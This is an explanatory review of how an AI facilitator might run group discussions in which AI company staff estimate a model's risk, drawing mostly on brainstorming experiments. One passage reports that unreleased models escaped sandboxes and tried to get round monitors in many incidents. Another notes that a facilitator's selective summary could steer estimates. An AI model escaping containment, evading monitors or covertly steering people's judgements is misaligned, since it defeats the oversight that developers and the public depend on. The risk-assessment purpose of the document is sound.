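# AI-facilitated group elicitation of risk estimates from AI developers' staff: what brainstorming research suggests

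## What staff are asked to estimate, and why asking a group is difficult

In AI-facilitated group elicitation of risk estimates, the staff who build and test an AI model estimate how dangerous it is. They discuss a question about the model, a large language model manages the discussion, and a rule agreed beforehand combines their answers into one figure. No published trial appears to have tested this whole procedure with AI developers' staff. Most of the relevant evidence comes from studies of other groups and tasks, such as students brainstorming under time limits or online volunteers choosing between job candidates.

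Suppose a company has trained a new model but not yet released it. The company asks twelve employees, from an engineer who joined last month to the research director, how likely it is that within a year the model will break into computers outside the company, without the company's permission, and cause at least $100 million of damage. The company wants a probability within an hour.

### Listing scenarios and estimating probabilities

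To answer, the employees have to work out how the harm could happen and estimate how likely it is. For example, an agent running on the model might escape from a test environment, or a customer might give it far more access than anyone intended. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls these two tasks scenario building and risk estimation. It draws on Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 definition of a risk as a triplet: a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. The company has already fixed the consequences at $100 million or more, so the twelve employees only have to supply the scenarios and their likelihood.

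A little arithmetic shows how the two are connected. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) calculates risk as the product of three terms: how often an event occurs that could start the sequence, how probable it is that the sequence then runs to its end, and how large the resulting harm is. If there are f such starting events in a year, and each independently has a probability p of ending in the harm, then the chance of at least one harm in the year is

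1 − (1 − p)^f.

With 50 starting events and a one-in-a-thousand chance each time, the total is about 4.9%. If one of the twelve remembers a separate route that nobody else had thought of, with a 3% chance of its own, and the two routes are independent, the total rises to about 7.7%. A group that never hears of that route will probably give too low a figure, unless its members deliberately allow for scenarios they have missed.

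Listing scenarios resembles brainstorming, which the writer Alex Osborn popularised in the 1950s. Under Osborn's rules, participants suggest as many ideas as possible, the wilder the better, and build on each other's suggestions without criticising them. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) describes brainstorming as partly a task in which contributions add up and partly one in which only the good ideas matter. Either way, an extra idea does little harm, because somebody can cross out a poor one later.

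Estimating a probability differs from listing scenarios because another estimate helps only if it brings the group's figure closer to the truth. If the harm does not happen, nobody learns whether 5% was a better answer than 1%. Repeating a colleague's scenario adds nothing to the list, but an employee who moves towards a colleague's number may be responding sensibly to good evidence or simply deferring, and nobody can tell which from the new number alone.

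Findings about brainstorming carry over to risk estimation only in part. This is an inference from the structure of the two tasks, and nobody has measured it on AI developers' staff. When people have to wait for a turn to speak, the group can lose a scenario or a reason for thinking one likely, but it need not lose anyone's estimate, because everyone can type a number at the same time. Fear of looking foolish could distort both brainstorming and estimation. One person's number can also influence another's. This effect has no close counterpart in a count of ideas, so evidence about it has to come from research on numerical judgement.

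Some risk researchers separate thinking of scenarios from estimating their risks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the researchers selected and constructed their scenarios before estimating how much AI adds to each risk. For one scenario, they asked nine cybersecurity experts for estimates using the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and see anonymous feedback between rounds. A single hour-long meeting with one question invites people to do both tasks at once, and to start defending numbers before they have finished thinking of scenarios.

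### Why ask staff, and why ask them together

Employees of AI companies have seen things that outsiders have not. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources who say that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some of these sources believe the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

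Staff also have the incident records. Mills (2026) reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that in September 2026 the two companies and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had, for example, escaped a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) or tried to get round a monitor. Many were not yet public. Outsiders can infer little from the total alone, because the companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, some designed to provoke misbehaviour, so even a low rate of incidents produces a large count. The people who ran the tests are better placed to say which incidents were provoked, which safeguards failed and what stopped the model.

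Outside assessors can obtain some of this if the companies agree. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, piloted this approach for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Four developers gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. They could redact that information and could leave the pilot without public notice. Another way to get this kind of knowledge is to ask staff directly. METR noted that Anthropic has already based one risk judgement primarily on an internal survey of 16 employees. Staff know more than outsiders, but that doesn't make them good forecasters, and they also have more to lose from an unwelcome answer.

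A poll would be the simplest way to ask them, but it doesn't combine facts that different employees know. Suppose the new engineer knows that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks in March, and a colleague in the security team knows that a test agent made some odd outside connections during the same two weeks. Each fact looks minor alone, but anyone who knew both would probably raise their estimate. In a poll, each employee answers knowing only one of the facts, and averaging their answers doesn't show what they would have estimated if they had known both. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a well-known example of the same failure. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, different US agencies each held clues to the plot, but a culture of restricting information kept any one of them from putting the clues together.

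Discussion also lets people check one another's reasons. The director's 1% may depend on a safeguard that somebody else in the room has seen fail. In *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) support consulting diverse groups partly because members bring different perspectives, share information and cross-examine each other's reasoning. A few minutes of discussion can also reveal that two employees gave different numbers because they read the question differently, with one counting only damage that the model does unprompted and the other including misuse by customers.

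Obtaining such numbers is formally called *expert elicitation*. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the process of quantifying and combining expert knowledge, often for decisions where data are limited. Jiang and colleagues work on trials of treatments for rare diseases, and they suggest asking each doctor for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best estimate, and a degree of confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. The research director might answer the same four questions with 0.5%, 6%, 2% and "80% sure". These answers are more informative than 2% alone, and they give colleagues something to question.

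### How a group loses what its members know

Brainstorming researchers compare two kinds of group. In an *interactive group*, which Diehl and Stroebe call a "real" group, people work on the task together and hear or read one another's ideas, as the twelve employees would around a table or in a shared chat. In a *nominal group*, people work alone, and someone then pools their output and removes the duplicates. The twelve would be a nominal group if each wrote a list of scenarios alone and an assistant merged the lists. The comparison is useful because, as Diehl and Stroebe explain, the pooled list represents what one would expect if interaction neither helped nor hindered. For probabilities, the nearest equivalent to the pooled list is a plain average of the twelve private estimates.

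Three explanations for lost contributions recur in this research. One is *production blocking*, the loss of ideas that occurs because only one person can speak at a time. It can happen even when nobody is rude or overbearing. In *Production blocking and idea generation*, Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx attribute the loss to the delay between having an idea and being able to express it. While the director is talking, the engineer thinks of a way the model could reach outside computers through a supplier's software. When the engineer's turn comes eight minutes later, the engineer has forgotten the idea, or the conversation has moved on and it no longer seems worth raising. Listening to others can also make it harder to think of more ideas.

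*Social loafing*, which Diehl and Stroebe call free riding, is putting in less effort because the group pools its contributions or because others seem likely to supply them. For example, an evaluation specialist in a group of twelve might plan to reread the incident log before the meeting, then skip it because some of the others will probably have done so. If all twelve assume this, nobody rereads the log. According to Diehl and Stroebe, people may be tempted to free ride because they expect that nobody can tell who contributed what, or because they believe their own contribution would make no difference.

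*Evaluation apprehension* is holding back a contribution for fear of how others will judge it. Suppose the engineer privately thinks the risk is 15%, but three senior colleagues have just said 1% or 2%, and one of them will have a say in the engineer's next promotion. The engineer says "maybe 3%". In a safety team, a low estimate may be the embarrassing one, so the pressure can be to give a higher number.

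These losses can look identical to an observer, who sees an employee sit through the hour and say almost nothing. The remedies differ and can work against each other. Letting everyone type at once removes the wait but does little for an employee who fears the reaction to a signed message. Removing the names may relieve that fear but also makes it harder to see who has done no work, which is one of the conditions for loafing. Anybody designing such a meeting needs some idea of which loss is the largest.

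### AI facilitators and conversational swarms

A facilitator helps a group do its work without being a member of it. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) distinguish two types of intervention by facilitators. Process interventions structure the discussion by keeping time, drawing in people who have not spoken, and summarising what the group has covered. Content interventions add the facilitator's own judgement or new information about the topic.

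An *AI facilitator* is a large language model that manages a human discussion by summarising, prompting or questioning. Córdova and colleagues built one that summarises the conversation, prompts members who have gone quiet, and plays devil's advocate when the group seems to be agreeing too quickly. Among the twelve employees, it might point out after twenty minutes that the security team has not commented on the monitoring failure. Researchers have tested such facilitators in experiments with small groups.

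Some AI agents in meetings are not facilitators in this sense, because they intervene in the content of the discussion. The "scouting agents" of Schumann, Bader and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*, search the internet for facts that a discussion seems to lack and then contribute them. The boundary between process and content is not sharp. A summary that mentions four reassuring facts and omits the alarming one is nominally about process, but it could still move everyone's estimate. *Steering* means a shift like this, caused by the facilitator rather than by the members' own evidence.

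A single conversation among hundreds of people is unworkable because nearly everyone would spend nearly all of the time waiting to speak. A *conversational swarm* is meant to avoid this by dividing people into many small, simultaneous discussions, with AI agents that carry points between them. *Towards Collective Superintelligence* (2024) puts four to seven people in each subgroup and compares the network to a school of fish, in which each fish responds only to its neighbours but information still crosses the whole school. *Towards Collective Superintelligence, a Pilot Study* (2023) gives the example of 400 people in 80 groups, each with an AI observer that expresses the group's insights in neighbouring groups. Such an observer is a *relay agent* (the developers' term is "conversational surrogate"). If an AI company consulted 400 staff this way, a remark about a failed monitor made in one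 group of five could reach people who would never have been in the same meeting.

### What it means to dominate

People who complain that somebody dominated a meeting may mean that the person talked the most, changed the other members' estimates the most, or had the most weight in the final figure.

Some invented numbers show how far apart these can be. Suppose that before the discussion the research director thinks the risk is 1% and the other eleven employees all think it is 10%. The final figure is a weighted average,

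P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₂p₁₂,

where each p is one employee's estimate, each w is the weight it receives, and the weights add up to one. With equal weights the result is 9.25%.

- A product manager, one of the eleven, talks for half of the hour and persuades nobody. The manager has dominated the airtime, and the figure is still 9.25%.
- The director speaks for one minute, and the other eleven each move halfway towards 1%, to 5.5%. The figure falls to about 5.1%, although the director used hardly any airtime and still has a weight of only one twelfth.
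- Nobody changes their mind, but the rule gives the director half of the total weight. The figure is 5.5%, and it would have been the same if the director had stayed silent.

Measures of participation inequality show only how unevenly members share the turns or words. When Schumann and colleagues write of a few participants dominating the dialogue, they mean the variance in how much each member contributes. A facilitator could equalise contributions perfectly while everyone went on deferring to the director. An equally weighted average wouldn't remove that deference, because the members' estimates already reflect it.

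Influence and unequal weight are sometimes justified. If the director has seen test results that the others have not, the others should adjust their estimates. Some elicitation methods deliberately give more weight to people who have done well on seed questions, which are questions from the same field whose answers the organisers can check. Hanea and colleagues point out that a reliable score takes many more seed questions when experts are judging the probabilities of events than when they are estimating measurable quantities. It would be hard to write any suitable questions for a kind of harm that has never happened.

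Jiang and colleagues recommend a procedure that treats the three separately. The facilitator keeps forceful personalities from monopolising the discussion. The experts see one another's first estimates without names, so that seniority and reputation have less influence on how those estimates are judged. A mathematical rule, which can give every expert the same weight, then produces the final figure.

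## Why brainstorming groups produce fewer ideas than people working alone

In the 1957 edition of *Applied Imagination*, Alex Osborn claimed that the average person who follows his brainstorming rules can think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. If he was right, a company that wants a full list of the ways its model could cause harm should have its twelve employees brainstorm together.

Taylor, Berry and Block published the first test of this claim in 1958. They gave the same three problems to twelve groups of four men and to 48 men who worked alone, all following Osborn's rules. Afterwards they randomly sorted the 48 men into twelve nominal groups of four and scored each nominal group as if its members had worked together. Osborn had claimed that people think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone, but the nominal groups produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the real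 groups. They also did better on three measures that took account of quality.

A nominal group's score is the number of different scenarios its members write down while working alone. Suppose four employees each spend fifteen minutes alone and list ten scenarios, which makes forty entries. If all four thought of a customer giving the model too much access, that scenario counts only once, which removes three entries. If two other scenarios each appear on two lists, that removes two more, and the nominal group scores 35. If duplicates weren't removed, the group would get credit four times for the most obvious idea. A real group's score is the number of different scenarios its members mention in fifteen minutes together.

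Rietzschel and Nijstad (2020), in *Group Creativity*, describe this as a comparison of equal person-hours, because each side uses the same number of people for the same length of time. It may still look unfair, because in a fifteen-minute session four people in separate rooms can all talk at once and have up to an hour of speaking time between them, while four people around a table have to share the fifteen minutes.

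Later researchers mostly got the same result as Taylor and his colleagues. Diehl and Stroebe listed 22 experiments, and nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them. The other four, all with groups of two, found no difference. Most of this research used students, but *The effect of group participation on brainstorming effectiveness for 2 industrial samples* (Dunnette, Campbell and Jaastad, 1963) reports an experiment with 48 research scientists and 48 advertising staff at 3M. Each person worked on some problems alone and on others in a group of four. The nominal groups produced more ideas there too, so the result does not depend on participants being students or unfamiliar with the kind of work.

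A longer list is useful only if some of the extra ideas are good. Researchers usually call an idea good if it scores above a cut-off for both originality and feasibility. Rietzschel (2005), in *From Quantity to Quality*, cites two studies in which the number of good ideas correlated with the total number of ideas at 0.82 and 0.69. Average quality usually stays about the same, so a longer list contains more good ideas and more bad ones.

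### Do people in groups try less hard?

Diehl and Stroebe, psychologists at the University of Tübingen, ran four experiments to find out how much social loafing, evaluation apprehension and production blocking each contribute to the gap.

Diehl and Stroebe first tested whether loafing explains the difference. Members of a real group know that the researchers will pool their ideas, whereas people working alone probably assume that their output will be looked at separately, and they might work harder for that reason. To separate the effect of working in a group from the effect of expecting individual assessment, Diehl and Stroebe asked 48 schoolboys aged 15 to 17 how to improve relations between Germans and foreign "guest workers". The boys worked for fifteen minutes, some in groups of four and some alone. Within each arrangement, the researchers told some boys that they would compare each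 boy's output with another individual's, and told the rest that they would assess only the combined output of four.

Individual assessment raised the average from 24 ideas to 32 in real groups, and from 65 to 84 in nominal groups, whose members worked alone. Nominal groups still produced about 2.6 times as many ideas as real groups, compared with 2.7 times without individual assessment. Even nominal groups without individual assessment, whose members had more reason to loaf, produced twice as many ideas as real groups with it (65 against 32). Whether people worked together or alone accounted for about 83% of the variation in the number of ideas, and the type of assessment for about 8%. The number of good ideas followed a similar pattern. Under individual assessment, real groups averaged 3 good ideas and nominal groups about 13.

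Diehl and Stroebe suggest that loafing had only a small effect because brainstorming is so easy. The boys had to stay for fifteen minutes whatever they did, and saying an idea aloud takes almost no effort, so they gained little by leaving the work to others. Loafing had much larger effects in studies of rope pulling, clapping and shouting.

*Social Loafing*, a 1993 meta-analysis of 78 studies by Karau and Williams, found that people tend to make less effort when working collectively, across many tasks and kinds of participant. How much less depended especially on whether anyone could evaluate their individual contributions, how well they expected their co-workers to perform, how meaningful they found the task, and their culture. Many of an AI developer's staff presumably care a great deal about whether their model is dangerous, which should reduce loafing. But they also work with very capable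 colleagues, and it is tempting to leave a job to somebody who will do it well.

The effort needed to contribute also matters. Typing a probability takes seconds, but rereading an incident log properly might take an afternoon. If Diehl and Stroebe are right about why their schoolboys loafed so little, their result is weak evidence about whether employees will prepare for a meeting. This loafing would happen before the meeting, so a facilitator who measured only participation during the meeting would miss it.

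People also loaf when they believe others will make the same contribution anyway. Harkins and Petty tested this in 1982 by asking people to think of uses for an object, write each one on a card, and drop the cards into a shared container, so nobody could tell who wrote what. People who believed every member had a different object produced more ideas than people who believed they all had the same one. By analogy, a company might get more from its employees by asking one to think about test environments and another about customers' access than by asking all twelve to think about everything. But it would lose some independent checks, because only one person would have thought hard about each area.

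### Fear of being judged

In their second experiment, Diehl and Stroebe tested whether evaluation apprehension reduces output when nobody else is present. They put 36 psychology students in separate rooms and gave each student fifteen minutes on each of two topics. They told one third of the students that judges behind a one-way mirror would rate their ideas for quality and originality. They told another third that a camera was recording them and that the film would be shown in social psychology classes. The remaining students had neither a mirror nor a camera.

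The students without an audience averaged about 47 ideas per topic. Those with judges and those who expected classmates to watch the film both averaged about 26, roughly 45% fewer. The drop was just as clear for dull topics, such as how to improve television entertainment, as for topics on which an honest suggestion might offend fellow students, such as how to reduce the number of guest workers. The researchers had expected it only for the potentially offensive topics. The students who expected to be judged did not report feeling less at ease than the others. People can apparently censor themselves heavily without saying afterwards that they felt uncomfortable, so a survey in which staff say they felt free to speak would be weak evidence that they spoke freely.

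This experiment shows that fear of judgement can reduce output, but not that it explains the gap between real and nominal groups. It could explain the gap only if people in real groups were more afraid than people working alone. Diehl and Stroebe reasoned that, if so, adding outside judges should make little difference to group members, who would already be afraid, but should sharply reduce the output of people working alone.

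They tested this in a third experiment with 64 students, again on the topic of guest workers. They varied three things at once: whether people worked together or alone, whether they expected individual or pooled assessment, and whether they faced both the judges and the camera or neither. The average numbers of ideas were:

| | Pooled assessment | Individual assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Real groups, no judges or camera | 34.5 | 52.5 |
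| Real groups, judges and camera | 36 | 40 |
| Nominal groups, no judges or camera | 82 | 102 |
| Nominal groups, judges and camera | 78 | 66 |

Real groups did much worse than nominal groups in every condition. As predicted, the judges and camera reduced output somewhat more among people working alone than in groups, but the difference was not statistically significant. The prediction also assumes that an audience can't make group members much more afraid than they already are. If it can, output could fall in both kinds of group even if fear caused part of the original gap. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gap comes from fear.

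The table shows a conflict between reducing loafing and reducing the fear of being judged. Without an audience, individual assessment raised the nominal groups' output from 82 ideas to 102. With an audience of judges and a camera, individually assessed groups produced 66 ideas, against 78 for those whose output would be pooled. The audience made almost no difference when the students expected only pooled assessment.

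Diehl and Stroebe explain the conflict by what people thought the assessors wanted. Osborn's rules call for as many ideas as possible, so students who expected their ideas only to be counted tried to produce more. People who expect judges to rate quality and originality have a reason to withhold doubtful ideas. If this is right, the effect of putting names on contributions depends on who will read them and why. Employees have a reason to do the work if they know an administrator will check that everyone submitted some scenarios, but they have a reason to submit only safe scenarios if they expect the research director to decide whether each one is sensible.

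A company could let an outside administrator see who wrote what while colleagues and managers see only the text. The administrator could notice an empty submission without exposing anyone to the director's judgment. None of the four experiments tried this arrangement, and it would only work if employees trusted the administrator. In a group of twelve specialists, a scenario's details might also reveal who wrote it.

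### The experiment with lights

Since real groups cannot avoid taking turns when they talk, Diehl and Stroebe's fourth experiment tested production blocking by making people in separate rooms wait for one another. They then checked whether these people's output fell to the level of a real group's.

They asked 60 psychology students, in sets of four, how to reduce unemployment in Germany. In three of the conditions, each student sat alone with a microphone and a panel of four lights, one for each member of the set. A sensor switched on a person's light when that person started talking and switched it off after 1.5 seconds of silence. The researchers then varied what the lights meant and whether the students could hear one another. They also ran ordinary groups around a table and ordinary soloists for comparison. The sets of four produced the following average numbers of different ideas:

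- Ordinary groups produced 56.
- Students who could speak only when no other light was on, and who heard the others through earphones, produced 38.
- Students who had to wait for the lights but could not hear the others produced 46.
- Students who saw the lights but could ignore them, and could not hear the others, produced 103.
- Ordinary soloists produced 106.

Having to wait cut output by more than half. Whether people had to wait accounted for 96% of the variation between the conditions, and the remaining differences were not statistically significant. This makes several other explanations less likely. The students who waited in silence could not have been distracted by their colleagues' ideas and had no reason to fear their reactions, because they and their colleagues could not hear one another. Yet they did about as badly as everybody else who had to wait.

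The main weakness of these experiments is their small size. Each involved dozens of students, but a group of four counts as only one observation. The first and fourth experiments had three groups in each condition and the third had two, so a single talkative or quiet group could change an average considerably. This matters less for blocking, where the difference was very large and nine sets of students who had to wait were compared with six who did not. It matters a lot for the conflict between individual assessment and fear, because the figures of 102 and 66 each come from only two nominal groups. The direction of the difference between them is more trustworthy than its exact size.

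A larger study, the 1992 thesis *The Effects of Evaluation and Production Blocking on the Performance of Brainstorming Groups*, supports the finding on blocking. It used 171 psychology students in 57 groups of three. Groups with little blocking produced significantly more ideas than groups with a lot of it, while outside evaluation had no significant harmful effect. An earlier study by Maginn and Harris also found that judges behind a one-way mirror made no difference to people working alone. The evidence on fear of evaluation is therefore less consistent than the evidence on blocking. According to *Why brainstorming in groups impairs creativity*, Diehl and Stroebe's 1987 and 1991 studies identified blocking as the main cause of the loss.

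### Why waiting costs ideas

Group members had time to spare, so the simplest explanation, that groups run out of time, does not account for their producing fewer ideas. In the ordinary groups of the fourth experiment, talk filled only 73% of the session, which left about four of the fifteen minutes silent. Anyone waiting to share an idea could have done so in the silences. The students who had to wait rated the time available as sufficient, just as the others did. In the first experiment, groups had expressed more than 90% of their ideas within ten to twelve minutes.

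Diehl and Stroebe considered two other possibilities. People can hold only a few ideas in short-term memory, so someone holding one until their turn may be unable to develop the next. Alternatively, waiting may affect motivation. A person working alone feels some obligation to fill the fifteen minutes, while a group member can relax and let the others talk.

Later experiments favoured the explanation based on memory. Nijstad and colleagues put individuals at computer terminals and imposed delays between having an idea and being able to enter it. Long delays disrupted the organisation of people's thinking, meaning roughly that they were less able to follow an idea with related ones. Unpredictable delays made people move less freely between different kinds of idea. Ordinary conversation imposes both kinds of delay, since nobody knows how long the director will talk or who will speak next.

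The same researchers developed a theory of what goes wrong, called *search for ideas in associative memory* (SIAM). *How the group affects the mind* (2006) describes idea generation as a repeated search with two stages, in which a person first activates relevant knowledge and then uses it to produce ideas. When a search produces nothing, the person can try another starting point, but gives up after enough failures. Waiting for a turn interferes with both stages.

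An engineer might think of the model reaching outside computers through a supplier's software. This brings to mind an automatic update system, a contractor's account and a shared password, each of which could suggest another route. An engineer who can type the first idea immediately may think of a second and third within a minute. But if the engineer has to remember the first idea while listening for a gap in the conversation, the related knowledge fades before it suggests the other two routes, and the engineer mentions only one.

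Waiting to speak, then, prevents members from thinking of some ideas at all. A facilitator who asks for additions at the end of the meeting can recover a scenario that a member remembered but kept back, but not one that nobody thought of because they were waiting. Members may not notice the loss. In the experiment with lights, students who had to wait were no more likely than the others to report leaving ideas unsaid.

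SIAM may also help explain why people still believe in group brainstorming. Rietzschel and Nijstad report that people in North America, Western Europe and Japan expect groups to do better than individuals. According to *How the group affects the mind*, failed searches for ideas strongly affect how much people enjoy brainstorming and how satisfied they are with it. People working alone notice whenever they can't think of an idea, while group members can spend those moments listening to a colleague and leave feeling that the session went well. Employees' satisfaction with a risk meeting would therefore be a poor guide to how complete its list of scenarios is.

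Other people's ideas can help as well as interrupt. A colleague's remark about suppliers may bring to mind knowledge that the engineer would not have thought to use. *Beyond productivity loss in brainstorming groups* (2010) concludes that exchanging ideas can be stimulating, and that this benefit might appear once people no longer have to wait. Written and electronic brainstorming are attempts to get this benefit. But Fradera (2011), in *Stuck on your ideas*, describes research on how hearing other people's ideas narrows people's own thinking. If the first speaker describes a customer misusing the model, the next five scenarios may all be about customers.

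The time limit matters too. In a 1999 study, Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx found that groups without time pressure made up for the effects of blocking by continuing for longer. Most brainstorming experiments stop everyone after a fixed period, and a company that wants an answer within the hour would do the same. A group that could continue until it ran out of ideas might lose fewer ideas to blocking, but it would take more of its members' time.

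### What makes the loss larger

*Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Mullen, Johnson and Salas, 1991), a meta-analysis of the earlier studies, confirmed that brainstorming groups produce significantly fewer and worse ideas than nominal groups. The loss was larger in bigger groups, when an experimenter was present, and when people spoke their ideas into a tape recorder instead of writing them down.

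These patterns do not point to a single cause. An experimenter in the room most likely reduces the number of ideas by making people afraid of judgement, since being watched should discourage loafing. Blocking could explain the effect of speech, because people who speak have to take turns and people who write do not. But a recorded voice also makes it easy to tell who said what, which may add to the fear of judgement. Larger groups make all three problems worse because their members wait longer, have more people judging them, and can more easily assume that somebody else will do the work.

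The effect of group size on waiting is easy to see with a rough calculation. Suppose that each person wants to speak 10% of the time, independently of the others. When one member of a group of n people has something to say, the chance that at least one other member also wants to speak is

1 − (1 − 0.1)^(n − 1).

This comes to 27% in a group of four and 69% in a group of twelve. Real conversations are less random than this, because one remark prompts another, but the conflict between speakers still grows quickly. If talk filled 73% of an hour-long meeting, the share it filled in the experiment with lights, twelve people speaking equally would have less than four minutes each.

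Most of the experiments described here used groups of two to four people. Bouchard and Hare tested the largest groups, of five, seven and nine, and found that the gap between real and nominal groups widened as the groups grew. A single spoken discussion among twelve employees would probably lose more ideas than the published averages suggest, although these results don't give an exact figure for twelve.

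### From lists of ideas to estimates of risk

The main risk from production blocking is a shorter list of scenarios. Suppose that twelve employees working alone would find 20 independent routes to a harm, each with a 0.5% chance of causing it within the year. The total chance would be about 9.5%. If a discussion cut the list by the same proportion as in the experiment with lights, they would find about nine of the routes, and the total for those routes would be only 4.4%.

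The true effect on the estimate would probably be smaller, because the likeliest routes tend to be obvious. Somebody will surely mention a customer with too much access, for example. But a missing idea may be harder to replace in a company than in a laboratory. When students list ways to reduce unemployment, one may well suggest what another missed. If only one employee knows how the supplier's update system works, nobody else can supply the scenarios that employee misses. On the other hand, McGlynn, McGurk and colleagues (2004) point out in *Brainstorming and task performance in groups constrained by evidence* that researchers usually treat brainstorming as divergent thinking, in which people range as widely as they can. Risk scenarios have to fit what staff know about the model, so there may be fewer of them to lose.

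Groups also have to choose which scenarios to examine. In *Productivity is not enough* (Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe, 2006), nominal groups again produced more ideas than interactive ones. But Rietzschel and Nijstad report that across several such experiments, the ideas groups selected were no better than the average of those they had produced. People tended to prefer feasible ideas to original ones. A group with the same preference might keep familiar risk scenarios and drop the strange one that nobody had prepared for.

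Diehl and Stroebe recommend that people produce ideas alone and then meet to discuss and evaluate them. The evidence fairly directly supports producing risk scenarios alone, but it is less clear that the group would then evaluate them well. According to Rietzschel and Nijstad, groups do better than individuals when a problem has a demonstrably correct answer, because only one member has to find it and the others can recognise it. If a harm has never happened, a group member who estimates its probability at 5% can't demonstrate to the others that this is correct.

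Evaluation apprehension, the fear of being judged, can worsen both the list of risks that staff produce and their probability estimates. None of the brainstorming experiments asked people for a probability, however, so we can't tell from them how much this fear would change an estimate.

The experiments may also understate how much employees would fear being judged. The students risked little more than strangers or classmates watching them on film, while an employee's audience can include people who decide on promotions. Diehl and Stroebe thought it plausible that members of a brainstorming group do not inhibit one another much, because the rules forbid criticism. A company can forbid criticism while its employees list scenarios, but not once they discuss probabilities, because the purpose of that discussion is to let them challenge one another's evidence.

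## Tools that let people contribute in parallel, from written notes to AI assistants

If a group loses most of its ideas because people have to wait their turn, the obvious remedy is to let everyone contribute at the same time. Facilitators have long done this, first with pen and paper and later with networked computers. More recently, researchers have added AI models that also suggest ideas.

### Writing on paper

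The *nominal group technique* is a meeting procedure that Delbecq, Van de Ven and Gustafson set out in a 1975 guide. Unlike the members of a nominal group, the participants meet and talk. The twelve employees would each first spend perhaps ten minutes silently writing down ways the model could cause the harm. They would then go round the table, each reading out one scenario per turn, until nobody had a new one. Next, they would discuss the list, mainly to clarify what each entry meant. Finally, each would privately rank or score the scenarios, and the facilitator would add up the votes.

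Silent writing prevents production blocking while people are still searching for ideas, which is when it does the most harm. Employees still wait for their turn to read, but they can't forget a scenario they have already written down. Loafing is also harder, since someone with an empty sheet has to pass in the first round. People may still fear being judged, because the engineer is expected to read the supplier scenario aloud in front of the director, and can avoid this by withholding it. The facilitator could collect unsigned sheets and read them out instead, but then nobody would know whose sheet was empty. The private vote at the end gives some protection, though employees cast it after hearing what the director thinks.

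In *brainwriting*, members write at the same time and pass their notes to one another. Rohrbach published a well-known version, Method 635, in 1969. Six people each write three ideas in five minutes, then hand their sheets to a neighbour, who reads them and adds three more. After six rounds, or half an hour, the group has up to 108 entries (6 people × 3 ideas × 6 rounds), including duplicates. The twelve employees could do this at two tables of six.

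Passing the sheets lets people build on one another's ideas. Rietzschel and Nijstad report that sharing ideas this way can lead people to ideas they probably wouldn't have had otherwise, and that groups do better when members actively combine and extend earlier ideas. The quota of three ideas per round discourages loafing but may encourage padding. Neighbours can recognise one another's handwriting, and the order of the sheets shows who wrote what, so an employee who fears the director's opinion has little more protection than in a conversation.

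### Typing at the same time

*The Effects of Interaction Frequency* (1993) describes *electronic brainstorming*, in which each participant sits at a terminal with the question at the top of the screen. Participants type ideas whenever they like and can read what the others have typed. The software can leave out the names. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Brainstorming Electronically*, people censor themselves most when an idea might sound critical of current practice or when the group includes their boss, and both could easily happen in a risk meeting at an AI company.

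*Electronic Brainstorming And Group Size* (Gallupe, Dennis and colleagues, 1992) compared brainstorming by typing with brainstorming aloud. At Queen's University in Canada, 120 students worked in groups of two, four or six. At the University of Arizona, 144 students worked in groups of six or twelve. Every group tried both methods. The larger groups produced more different ideas, and more good ones, when they typed, and their members were more satisfied. Typing made less difference in the smaller groups. This pattern is consistent with typing helping mainly because people don't have to wait their turn to speak, since people in a pair seldom wait long.

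People working alone also outperform spoken discussions, so Dennis and Valacich (1993), in *Computer Brainstorms*, compared electronic groups with nominal groups, whose members work alone. Groups of twelve people typing together did better than nominal groups, the reverse of the usual result for groups whose members interact. Valacich, Dennis and Connolly (1994), in *Idea Generation in Computer-Based Groups*, reported three experiments with groups of various sizes, in which large electronic groups again outperformed nominal groups of the same size. From a fourth experiment, they concluded that the absence of production blocking accounted for a significant part of the electronic groups' productivity. But it can't explain why they beat nominal groups, because people who work alone don't have to wait their turn either. Seeing other people's ideas must have helped in some way.

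It may have saved them from repeating one another. Suppose each employee, working alone, has a 30% chance of thinking of any given scenario. Among n employees, people will write that scenario down 0.3n times on average, and the chance that it appears at least once is

1 − 0.7^n.

With four employees, the scenario appears 1.2 times on average and has a 76% chance of appearing at least once, so about 37% of all entries are duplicates. With twelve, it appears 3.6 times on average and has a 98.6% chance of appearing at least once, so about 73% of entries are duplicates. Employees who could see a shared list could skip most of that repetition and look for something else. In this invented example, though, twelve people working alone would already find nearly every scenario of this kind, so a shared list would help only if rarer ones remained.

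*Group, Sub-Group, and Nominal Group Idea Generation* reports two studies in which a whole group typing together produced more and better ideas than the same number of people split into independent subgroups. A company that divided a large group of staff this way would probably lose some ideas unless it had a way to share them between subgroups.

### The dispute over electronic brainstorming

Pinsonneault and colleagues (1999), in *Electronic Brainstorming*, argued that the evidence for typing together over working alone was weak. Their own experiment compared working alone (nominal groups), typing together anonymously, typing together under one's name, and talking. They used both new and established groups, and both sensitive and less sensitive topics, to include conditions that ought to favour typing. Nominal groups significantly outperformed the other three overall, and did at least as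 well as the electronic groups even in the conditions that should have favoured typing.

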